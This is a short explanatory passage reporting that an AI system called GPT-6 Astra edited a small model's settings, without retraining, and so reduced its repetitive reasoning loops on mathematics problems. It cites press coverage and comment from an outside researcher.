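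In 93% of its answers, the small model repeated its reasoning until it ran out of space. After the edits, this fell to 33.1%. The change probably let the model use mathematics it had already learned, much as adjusting one bias let the digit classifier recognize 3s. The method did not significantly improve the mathematics of a second small model, which rarely repeated itself.

Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) reports that, in an audit, changing the model's settings alone recovered much of the lost performance. The edited models were thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to Hindustan Times. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, told the newspaper that Astra's ability probably came from training on earlier experiments in which people had done the same thing.
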